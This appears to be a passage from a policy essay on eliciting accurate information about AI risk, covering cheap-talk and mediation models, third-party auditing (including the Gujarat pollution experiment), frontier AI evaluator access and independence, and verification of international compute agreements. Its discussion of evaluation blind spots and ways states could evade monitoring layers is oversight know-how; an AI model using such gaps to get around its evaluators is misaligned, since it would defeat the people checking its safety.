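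In theory, governments can learn even more if the two reports arrive at the same time. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) describes a simple rule that works when both reporters are biased in the same direction. If both want light restrictions, governments believe the higher of the two scores. A lab then gains nothing by understating, because governments use the other lab's honest, higher score, and overstating only brings it tighter restrictions.

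But two labs that talk beforehand can agree to understate their scores, and neither is worse off. The rule also fails if the labs sometimes make mistakes. Governments would then want to take both scores into account, and each lab could lower the result by understating its own.

If the reporters lean opposite ways, full honesty on a scale from 0 to 1 is possible only if the sizes of their biases add up to no more than 0.5. It also requires governments to react strangely when the reports conflict. Suppose a developer wants restrictions 0.05 below its true score of 0.60, and a rival wants them 0.25 above it. The rival truthfully reports 0.60, but the developer claims 0.50. In one of Battaglini's equilibria, governments respond by assuming that the score is 0 and lifting all restrictions. This deters the developer from understating its score, because it wants restrictions of 0.55 and would find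 none far too lax. Real governments would hardly treat conflicting reports as proof that a system is harmless. Battaglini doesn't claim that such equilibria are plausible, and proves that the truthful ones no longer exist if there is even a tiny chance that the reporters are mistaken.

### Asking each reporter about something else

When a government needs to know two things instead of one, several reporters can usually reveal both fully, however strongly they disagree with the government (Battaglini 2002).

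Suppose a developer that sells coding tools wants lighter limits on its model's cyber skills but agrees with governments about biology. A drug company that uses the model wants lighter limits on biology but agrees with governments about cyber skills. Governments can take the biology score from the developer and the cyber score from the drug company. Neither firm can then move the decision the way it wants, so both may as well tell the truth.

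This can work even if each reporter is biased on both questions. Suppose the developer wants cyber restrictions 0.2 lower and biology restrictions 0.1 lower. With squared losses, its loss under the correct restrictions is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.050. If it could only trade one against the other, by lowering cyber restrictions 0.02 for every 0.04 that it adds to biology, its loss would rise:

0.18² + 0.14² = 0.052

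The reverse trade also brings its loss to 0.052. Governments can therefore believe the developer about this trade-off and learn the rest by asking a second reporter whose bias points in another direction. The method fails when the two biases point in exactly the same direction or exactly opposite ones, as with two developers that both want twice as much relief on cyber as on biology.

This equilibrium avoids several problems of the single-question case. The two reports concern different things, so governments never have to punish a contradiction. With squared losses, the reporters also can't gain by colluding. But Battaglini's 1999 draft assumes that scores have no upper or lower limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, some combinations of answers about trade-offs would be impossible, and governments would again have to decide how to interpret them.

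The assumption that both reporters know all the answers fits AI worst. A drug company probably knows little about a model's cyber capabilities, and the developer that knows most about them also profits from them.

### What do rivals know about each other?

A lab can test a competitor's model after its release, but while the competitor is using the model only internally, the lab has little more than rumours. Suppose that half of all systems are dangerous and that a rival lab learns the truth about 20 of every 100. It reports honestly on those 20 but warns about all of the other 80, because it benefits from restrictions on a competitor. It issues 90 warnings in total, 50 of them about dangerous systems. A warning therefore raises the governments' estimate of the chance that a system is dangerous only from 50% to 56%.

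The United States and China have opposing interests when they report on who is ahead. That should help bring out the truth, but each sees little of the other's unreleased systems. On whether frontier AI needs strict limits, each knows its own laboratories well, but neither wants them halted. Other governments should therefore treat reassurance from the two countries almost as if it came from one source, and the two could also agree to keep quiet.

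The theoretical models fit better when the reporters have seen the same evidence. This is true of employees of the same laboratory, and it would be true of two national testing institutes with access to the same version of an AI model. The secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, or a similar body, could collect the institutes' reports. It would have to keep the first report secret until it received the second, because an institute that has read the other's report can adapt its own.

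### A mediator that adds errors

Instead of adding reporters, governments can put a neutral mediator between themselves and the developer. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, looked for the best way to do this in Crawford and Sobel's model. The mediator has to add random errors to the developer's report. Only passing the report on, or leaving parts of it out, doesn't help, because the developer could do that itself.

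At a bias of 0.25, ordinary cheap talk conveys nothing. Suppose that developers report their scores privately to an institute. It publishes "high" for every system above 0.833. For a system below 0.833, it randomly publishes "low" with probability 0.9 and "high" with probability 0.1. Of 120 systems, 20 score above 0.833 and receive "high", and 10 of the other 100 also receive it. Governments know the procedure, so after "high" they impose the average score of those 30 systems, which is 0.75. After "low" they impose 0.417.

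Without the false alarms, "high" would bring restrictions of 0.917. A developer at 0.85 wants 0.60, so it would rather pretend to be low and get 0.417. The false alarms lower the restrictions for "high" to 0.75, which is close enough to 0.60 that the developer tells the truth. The remaining variance falls from 0.0833 to 0.0625, and the developer's average loss falls by the same amount.

More generally, the best that any mediator can achieve for a bias b of up to 0.5 is

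remaining variance = b × (1 − b) ÷ 3

Goltsman and colleagues show that a mediator beats direct talk with any fixed number of rounds when the bias is between 0.125 and 0.5. At a bias of 0.125 or less, two rounds of direct talk do as well as a mediator if the parties let chance decide part of how the conversation continues. Above 0.5, even a mediator can't help.

Britain's AI Security Institute could try this, since companies already give it early access to their models. It would have to hide from governments both the developers' private scores and which "high" findings were random. That is a lot to ask of a scientific body, because a third of its "high" findings would be wrong and it would know which ones. Interference would also be even harder to detect, because governments couldn't tell a random error from a favour to a company. A test that sometimes raises false alarms on its own could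 produce the same mixture of correct and incorrect "high" findings without anyone publishing a deliberate falsehood, but only if its error rate was about right and the developer couldn't influence the result.

### Mediators between states

When two governments negotiate limits on AI, each knows something the other doesn't. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, study two states that must either divide something or fight over it. Each is strong or weak and knows only its own strength.

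Suppose the prize is worth 1 and a fight destroys a fifth of it. Two equally strong states would each expect 0.40 from fighting, while a strong state would expect 0.72 against a weak one. A strong state offered half the prize will accept if it thinks its rival is weak with a probability of at most 31%. It would refuse if it knew its rival was weak.

The mediator therefore meets each side in private and doesn't reveal what it hears. It proposes an equal split to equal rivals, but sometimes also to unequal ones, so a strong state that is offered half can't tell whether its rival is strong or weak. A weak state can admit its weakness because its rival may never find out. Hörner and colleagues prove that such a mediator prevents as many wars as an arbitrator that can enforce its decisions. But the mediator must also be willing to quit sometimes when both sides claim to be strong, or weak states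 would bluff. If it can't commit to that, mediation may be no better than direct talk.

Switzerland, where the American and Chinese delegations met in 2024, might host such meetings. The UN panel would be a poor host because its job is to publish what it finds. A published comparison of two countries' systems could make an agreement harder, since the stronger side would learn how much it could demand.

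A mediator may also have information of its own, and then neutrality can be a handicap. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) considers a mediator who advises one side to make a concession because the other is determined to fight. Kydd argued in an earlier version, quoted in Harvard University's *Which side are you on?* (2002), that a mediator who only wants to prevent war has a strong incentive to say this even if it isn't true.

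Suppose Washington is deciding whether to demand stricter limits on Chinese laboratories. If Beijing is flexible, the demand has a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of ending the talks. If Beijing is firm, the chances are 20% and 80%. A mediator that shares Washington's goals gains 40 from a success and loses 60 if the talks end. A neutral one cares only about keeping the talks going, so it loses 60 if they end and gains nothing from a success. The table shows what each expects from the demand, compared with no demand at all:

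| Mediator | If Beijing is flexible | If Beijing is firm |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Washington's goals | +30 | −40 |
| Neutral | −6 | −48 |

The friendly mediator recommends making the demand only if Beijing is flexible, so Washington can believe the recommendation. Washington learns nothing from the neutral mediator, who advises against the demand whether or not Beijing is flexible.

Britain might therefore be better placed than a neutral country to tell Washington that Beijing won't give way, and China's World AI Cooperation Organization might be able to tell Beijing the same about Washington. Such a mediator may have to keep its sources secret, but it shouldn't hide its bias, because the bias makes it believable.

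In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, Kydd finds that neither a mediator biased toward one side nor one that wants only cooperation is effective at building trust between the two sides. Britain would therefore be a poor choice to persuade Beijing that Washington will respect a halt. But a mediator that wants to keep its reputation for honesty can build trust despite a limited bias. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues add that democracies have more to lose by deceiving the parties because their media are more likely to expose the deception.

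### Letting someone else decide

Governments could also let a better-informed party decide instead of asking it for advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that this is better as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. A developer that sets its own restrictions uses everything it knows, but sets them too low by the amount of its bias. A developer that only advises can at best convey a range, and this vagueness often harms governments more than the bias would.

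The table compares the governments' average loss in Crawford and Sobel's model. In the last column, the developer chooses its own restrictions but can't go below a minimum equal to its bias. Goltsman and colleagues prove that if the bias is at most 0.5, governments can't do better than this with any arrangement in which a third party's decision is binding.

| Bias | One round of direct talk | Best mediation | Developer decides freely | Developer decides above a minimum |
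|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0024 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0093 | 0.0087 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0521 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0720 | 0.0540 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 0.1173 | 0.0747 |

California and New York already delegate this way by letting large developers write the safety frameworks they must then follow. A legal minimum for a framework's contents would work like the last column.

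The case for delegation is much weaker near a halt trigger, because a developer that never wants to stop would use its freedom to continue, however dangerous its system was. The table also treats a restriction that is too lax as no worse than one that is too strict by the same amount, but governments may fear a missed danger far more than an unnecessary halt.

Dessein also finds cases where handing the decision to an intermediary is best. Suppose a developer has a bias of 0.30, and governments let a licensing agency with a bias of 0.15 in the same direction decide. The developer is more candid with the agency because they disagree less. The governments' loss is then 0.066, compared with 0.083 if they ask the developer directly and 0.072 if they let the developer decide. An agency with some sympathy for industry can therefore serve governments better than one that shares their views exactly,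 though too much sympathy would cancel the gain.

The agency would have to keep the developer's reports from the governments that appointed it. If those governments could read the reports and overrule the agency, the developer would in effect be reporting to them again and would be less candid. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Few governments would give up a veto over a system that might cause a catastrophe, and the conflict over such a system may well be extreme enough to justify keeping it.

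*Informational control and organizational design* shows that asking an expert for advice can still be better than delegating if the decision-maker can limit how precisely the expert knows the facts. This reverses Dessein's ranking when the two sides' preferences are fairly close. A government could limit what an outside consultant knows by providing only some of the test data. It can't do this with a developer, which built the system and runs its own tests, and it wouldn't want a developer to know less about a dangerous model.

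## What do independent audits and verification add?

An auditor can examine a model directly, whereas a mediator or licensing agency relies on what the developer chooses to tell it. A developer's claim that its model can't break into a certain kind of server is cheap talk. If an outsider tests the model with full access and publishes the result, governments have something much closer to evidence.

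Auditors, like developers, have interests that can affect what they report. Governments therefore gain from an audit only if it is easier to keep the auditor honest than the developer.

Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to lose that client for five years if it reports a danger. A false "safe" is worth $5 million to the evaluator. If someone repeats one audit in five and always spots a false result, the evaluator has a financial reason to be honest only if it would lose at least $25 million when caught, which may be more than a small firm has. Suppose instead that the government assigns evaluators by lot. A false "safe" no longer wins repeat business, so the developer would have to offer a bribe. If the bribe were $1 million, the evaluator would need to lose only $5 million when caught for honesty to be the better choice.

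### An experiment with pollution auditors

Economists tested a similar change in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, highly polluting plants there had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that they chose and paid themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator on an experiment with 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system for 2009 and 2010.

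| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) |
| Who checked the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of the readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

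Under the old system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Taking and analysing the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements and making up the numbers.

The repeat readings support this. Auditors in the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, with 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% of readings were over the limit and only 19% were in that range.

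Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings in the old system were false passes. The new system cut these by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

Governments could also learn more from a pass in the new system than in the old one. If auditors never failed a reading that was really within the limit, a pass in the old system raised the probability that a reading was within the limit from 56% to only 66%. In the new system, a pass raised it from 62% to 92%.

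Pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was not statistically significant. The share of readings within the limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from accurate reports, since the regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

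The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped just when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with repeat readings.

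The new system didn't get more plants to report. In both groups, about three in ten plants filed no audit in a typical year.

According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, the regulator approved the reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015. The reform kept random assignment, preset fees and rechecking by academic auditors.

### Who picks, pays and can silence AI evaluators?

AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators, as the plants did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which each evaluator negotiates its own confidential contract, and the developer can influence what the evaluator tests, when it does so and what it publishes. Evaluators get some of their money from philanthropists and some from the developers. Even an evaluator that takes no fee needs the developer's permission to test the next model, so it has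 a reason to soften its conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues want the industry to look urgently for other ways to pay evaluators, such as having insurers hire them or regulators run a common fund. They don't recommend a particular option because there is little evidence on which works best. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would gain from more auditing, so their criticism of how the industry pays evaluators is more persuasive than their case for auditing in general.

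An honest evaluator can still reach the wrong conclusion if it sees too little. Most evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time and access to the model's internal workings, evaluators could find abilities that ordinary questions miss. In the earlier example, the test detected 70% of dangerous systems, and a system that passed still had a 7% chance of being dangerous. If deeper access raised detection to 90%, that chance would fall to 2.4%.

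Developers have some legitimate reasons to limit access. An evaluator who learns how to get around a model's safeguards could leak the method, and one who works for several companies could carry trade secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think secure interfaces and confidentiality agreements can probably control these risks.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much they can establish. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, where auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. Only audits at the highest level could rule out serious deception, and nobody can yet carry out audits at either of the top two levels. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without good reason. Such scepticism about silence is justified here because the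 auditor knows that the withheld information exists.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished model shortly before its release also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened much earlier in development. The paper recommends evaluators who work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo had an interest in this recommendation, since it was preparing to become such an evaluator when it published the paper, but that does not weaken its point about timing.

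In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. Later that month, they and other industry leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits their companies to using independent outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company, and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing such ties. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but a harsh report could still damage a valuable partnership.

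On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Punto Informatico's Italian report *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says that six people from METR will be able to see almost everything except user data, legal matters and details of how the models are built. Anthropic can't forbid METR to publish, but it can require METR to redact information in a few categories agreed in advance. The limit on redactions matters because readers couldn't tell a clean report from a censored one if a company could delete whatever it liked.

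OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, whose terms are less demanding.

A company can also limit what evaluators learn by controlling its staff. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC article. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid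 to speak. If he is right, evaluators could lose information whatever the reason for the dismissals, because staff who fear for their jobs won't tell them where to look.

### How much of the Gujarat reform could AI copy?

A legal duty to undergo audits would not be enough to ensure accurate reporting. Auditors in Gujarat reported false numbers even though audits were already compulsory there. The European Union's Code of Practice requires signatories to get independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators, but still largely lets them choose the evaluator.

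Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms were active, all with similar qualifications. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, and many of their organisations specialise in one kind of danger. A regulator that needs a test for biological weapons risks can't assign it to a group that studies deception, but it could pick at random among the few competent groups or choose one itself.

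A common fund would be easier to set up, because developers could pay into it in proportion to their revenue. Evaluators would also need a right of access to models. Otherwise, even if an evaluator's income were secure, a developer could deny it access to the next model after an unwelcome report.

Rechecking would expose an evaluator who had skipped tests or falsified results. A second evaluator can rerun a sample of the tests on a stored copy of the model, which is easier than sampling a plant's waste again two weeks later. But rechecking wouldn't expose a test too weak to find a dangerous ability, since the second evaluator would get the same reassuring result. Paying evaluators for accuracy has the same weakness, because it would reward them for agreeing with the recheck rather than for finding what both had missed.

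Evaluators could instead earn more for finding dangers that others can confirm. They would have little room to invent dangers, but they might neglect real ones that are hard to demonstrate.

### Checking what another state reports

No regulator can send auditors into a foreign country's laboratories without its consent. But outsiders can sometimes check a government's reports from abroad, as scientists did with CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas once widely used to make insulating foam.

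Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting gases, governments report how much of them they produce. According to those reports, production of one such gas, CFC-11, had been close to zero since 2006. In 2018 scientists led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the amount in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year. In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Global emissions then fell sharply.

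Air samples taken over South Korea could detect emissions from China without China's permission and without exposing any factory's trade secrets. AI development doesn't give off anything as easy to interpret. Outsiders can see a large data centre and its power supply, but the same chips may be used to train a new model, run services for customers or do military work. To find out which, foreign monitors would need to see more, and they would also learn things unrelated to the agreement.

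The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare mainly because the access a state needs to confirm that its rival is complying can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies their argument to AI. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from outside, so checking them reveals little else. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector has to enter a working factory to find out which. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are large and conspicuous, but a monitor who checks how they are used could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory works.

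### Six ways to verify an agreement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of checks on compliance with rules on large-scale computing, which it defines as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Governments would first declare what their data centres are doing. Monitors would then check that the declarations are true and that there are no undeclared chips.

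| Layer | A statement it could check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | "These chips ran the code and data we declared" | Some features are common, but technical problems remain and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Devices that read the data passing between chips | "This group of chips did only the declared work" | Could be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
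| Power meters and other sensors | "The declared work accounts for all the computing at this site" | Could be added to existing sites, but the analysis needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | "We have no secret data centre" | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | "Nobody here worked on an undeclared model" | Could start with little preparation |
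| National intelligence | "We have no secret data centre" | Already exists, but other countries can't easily check its findings |

The last three layers could, in principle, check any of these statements. Baker and colleagues believe that each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, and that a government that fooled one would still have to fool the others. But they expect that states could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress, and many of the devices have yet to be built or properly tested. Their study, a working paper from the RAND research institute, had not been peer reviewed.

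The technical layers also need inspections, because someone has to install the meters and data readers, check them for tampering and perhaps count the chips. A host government may accept an engineer who visits a known data centre more readily than an inspector who may go anywhere, but only the inspector could look for a hidden site.

How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 63% with 100 people and about 10% with ten. A state might therefore keep a prohibited project very small, but training a frontier model and running the data centre both take many specialists.

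Whistleblowers, interviews and human spies are less independent as layers of verification than they appear, because all three depend on an insider being willing to talk. A government can weaken all of them by confining a project to a few loyal people. An employee who reports to a foreign body also risks prosecution for treason. Baker and colleagues discuss shielding whistleblowers from their own state by limiting what staff may report and keeping the reports out of public view. A government might accept those terms in an agreement and still punish anyone who reported under them.

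### Why computing power is easier to check than capability

Most of these methods check how a country uses its chips. This is a practical place to start because training a frontier model takes a lot of hardware and electricity. Monitors can look for both before the model is finished, but they cannot detect its capabilities this way.

Monitors could check some statements about capability. Baker and colleagues want governments to be able to prove that a specific model achieved a given score on a given test, without handing over the model. Such proof would stop a state from inventing a score or testing a weaker model instead. But proof of a low score wouldn't show that the model can't do better.

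A limit on training computation can also become outdated, even when compliance is verified. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed to reach a given capability every year. After three years, a model trained within the limit could do what once required eight times as much computation. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by running it longer on each problem, which rules about training would not cover. Daley therefore treats training computation as a useful warning sign, but not as a permanent measure of capability.

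If monitors discover a prohibited model only after its developer has trained and copied it, other governments find out too late to prevent it. Daley therefore wants checks during training and a quick way to challenge suspicious activity.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder, even though it catches more violations, because the same analysis also extracts more secrets. A rival might work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computing supply is, from a series of harmless-looking compliance records. The rival can also store the records and analyse them again years later with better AI. The inspected state will therefore offer less data, which leaves the other side with more doubt and a reason to demand more access.

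A simple calculation shows when this happens. Suppose the monitoring state will sign only if it has at least a 60% chance of detecting a violation. The host values the agreement at 30, and both detection and the harm from leaked secrets rise in proportion to the access it grants. Then:

least access needed = 0.60 ÷ chance of detection with full access

most access acceptable = 30 ÷ harm from full access

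| Situation | Detection with full access | Harm from full access | Least access needed | Most access acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present tools | 75% | 36 | 80% | 83% |
| Better analysis | 90% | 60 | 67% | 50% |
| Better analysis with secrets protected | 90% | 25 | 67% | 100% |

With present tools, the monitoring state and the host can only just reach an agreement. With better analysis, the monitoring state needs less access, but the access the host will accept falls even more, so they can't agree. In general, better tools make agreement easier only if they increase detection by a larger proportion than they increase the harm. Daley gives no numbers and doesn't claim that better tools always prevent agreement, so the outcome depends on which kind of tool governments build.

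Cryptographers have a strong reply, that secrets can be protected without giving up detection, as in the last row. A zero-knowledge proof proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A government could in principle use one to show that a training run stayed below the limit while keeping the code and data secret. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip whose contents even the computer's owner can't read, could run a test and release only the result.

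These tools aren't yet practical for frontier models. Charnock and colleagues say the tools probably have to handle very large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them widely. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK institute have tried secure enclaves for evaluations, but only on small systems that Anthropic didn't use in its products. Both governments would also have to trust the chips, which is difficult when one government may have designed or made them.

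Daley accepts that a well-designed proof can limit what it reveals, and he cites research that has measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks. He doubts that this is enough between hostile states, because the proof covers only the data that pass through it, and an intelligence agency can combine the result with satellite images, hiring records and chip shipments. But the agency can collect most of that information without an agreement, which weakens his objection. If the proof reveals only that a run stayed below the limit, it may add very little to what the agency already knows.

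His other objection, that no proof can establish how much remaining doubt a government should accept, is harder to answer with better technology. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number followed from the science. The two sides had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

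Opponents of an agreement can exploit the same uncertainty. An underground nuclear test is harder to detect if it takes place in a large cavity. This is difficult to do, but opponents of a complete test ban could still treat it as proof that verification was hopeless. In the calculation above, raising the required chance of detection from 60% to 70% would increase the access needed with present tools from 80% to 93%, more than the host would accept. An opponent could therefore block an AI agreement by describing a plausible way to cheat and insisting on a 70% chance of detection.

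Daley recommends that experts from both sides test monitoring methods together before their governments take fixed positions. They would measure what each method detects and what information it leaks, then publish their conclusions without explaining how to evade the monitoring. International scientists did similar work for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took them two decades. American and Chinese engineers could start sooner by testing monitoring devices on a data centre that contains nothing secret.

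## Would accurate reports make an AI race safer?

Audits and verification can make reports more accurate, but rivals read those reports too. A state that learns it is far behind may stop hurrying, while one that learns it is almost level may cut safety work to get ahead.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous new technology, such as a powerful AI system. Each state has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a state down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety level. The winner then uses the technology, which succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for both states.

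Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, the loser gets 1 minus its enmity, which is a number between 0 and 1. At an enmity of 0.9, the loser gets only 0.1, hardly better than a disaster.

The last ingredient is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−decisiveness × lead in performance))

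A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses the same kind of formula, with technological uncertainty in place of decisiveness. As that uncertainty approaches zero, the chance of winning with any lead, however small, approaches 100%.

### Close rivals and distant rivals

The effect of public information is easiest to see in this limiting case, where the better performer always wins. Suppose both states know both capabilities. The one behind can overtake by cutting safety, but it stops once a risky victory would be worth no more than letting the leader win. Its safety is then (1 − enmity) times the leader's. The leader can afford to be safer than its rival only by the size of the capability gap, so

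leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and (capability gap ÷ enmity)

With an enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.11, and the race ends in disaster 89% of the time. If the gap is 0.9 instead, the leader's safety is 1. The rival could then win only by cutting its own safety below 0.1, so it prefers the payoff of 0.1 it gets if the leader succeeds.

If each state knows only its own capability, the leader can't adjust its safety to the size of its lead. In the limiting case, its safety is its capability divided by (1 + enmity). Two states with capabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 then face a 68% chance of disaster, compared with 89% if they knew each other's capabilities. For states at 0.2 and 1.1, the chance is 42%, but it would be zero if capabilities were public.

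When luck matters more, states gain less by cutting safety. The table's values come from the model's equations for public information, again with an enmity of 0.9.

| Capability gap | Chance of disaster, decisiveness 3 | Decisiveness 10 | Limiting case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26% | 77% | 89% |
| 0.45 | 18% | 57% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 18% | 0% |

Whether publicity helps on average depends on how often rivals turn out to be close in capability and how much they then cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot the average risk for an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, and find that public information is safer than private information up to a decisiveness of about 6 and riskier above that.

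The crossing point depends on those two numbers, and the difference beyond it can be small. In the limiting case, the average chance of disaster is about 49% whether information is public or private. If capabilities ranged up to 2, it would be 38% with public information and 30% with private.

The model also includes a case in which neither state knows even its own capability. This is never riskier than the case in which each state knows only its own, because a state that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has little reason to gamble. That would be a poor argument against testing AI systems, though, since a developer that knows nothing about its system can't make it safe. The model omits this problem because it lets states choose their level of safety directly.

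### The missile gap and Sputnik

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States had built over 1,000 missiles by 1965, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that accurate information might have prevented the rush.

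Their own figures make this doubtful. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. More than 950 of the American missiles came after the correction. Washington may already have ordered some of them, but the false estimate can't be the whole explanation. The number of missiles is also weak evidence of how carefully a country developed them, which is what the model is about.

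Their example of dangerous publicity is Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. President Eisenhower had not been hurrying the American satellite programme, but after Sputnik he gave it priority. A launch failed in December, and the United States put a satellite into orbit in January 1958. This does look like a close rival speeding up, but Emery-Xu and colleagues concede in a note that the Space Race was probably less dangerous than many other technology races. Khrushchev also made his boast about missiles in the same month as Sputnik's launch, so it's hard to tell how much Americans were reacting to the satellite and how much to a false belief about Soviet missiles.

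An experiment casts some doubt on the idea that rivals relax when they are far apart. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people, who chose between safe and unsafe development each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more, but raised the risk of a setback at the end. Players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead.

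This evidence is weak. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the pattern after the data did not support the hypotheses they had registered in advance, and it was statistically significant in one version of their full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). In their game, a lead could grow by only half a step a round, so few players fell too far behind to catch up, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. There was clearer evidence that people tended to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model leaves out such reactions because each state chooses its level of safety only once.

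### When rivals can respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI developers who can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced developer is ahead of it. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits. The developers can race at full speed or practise restraint by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

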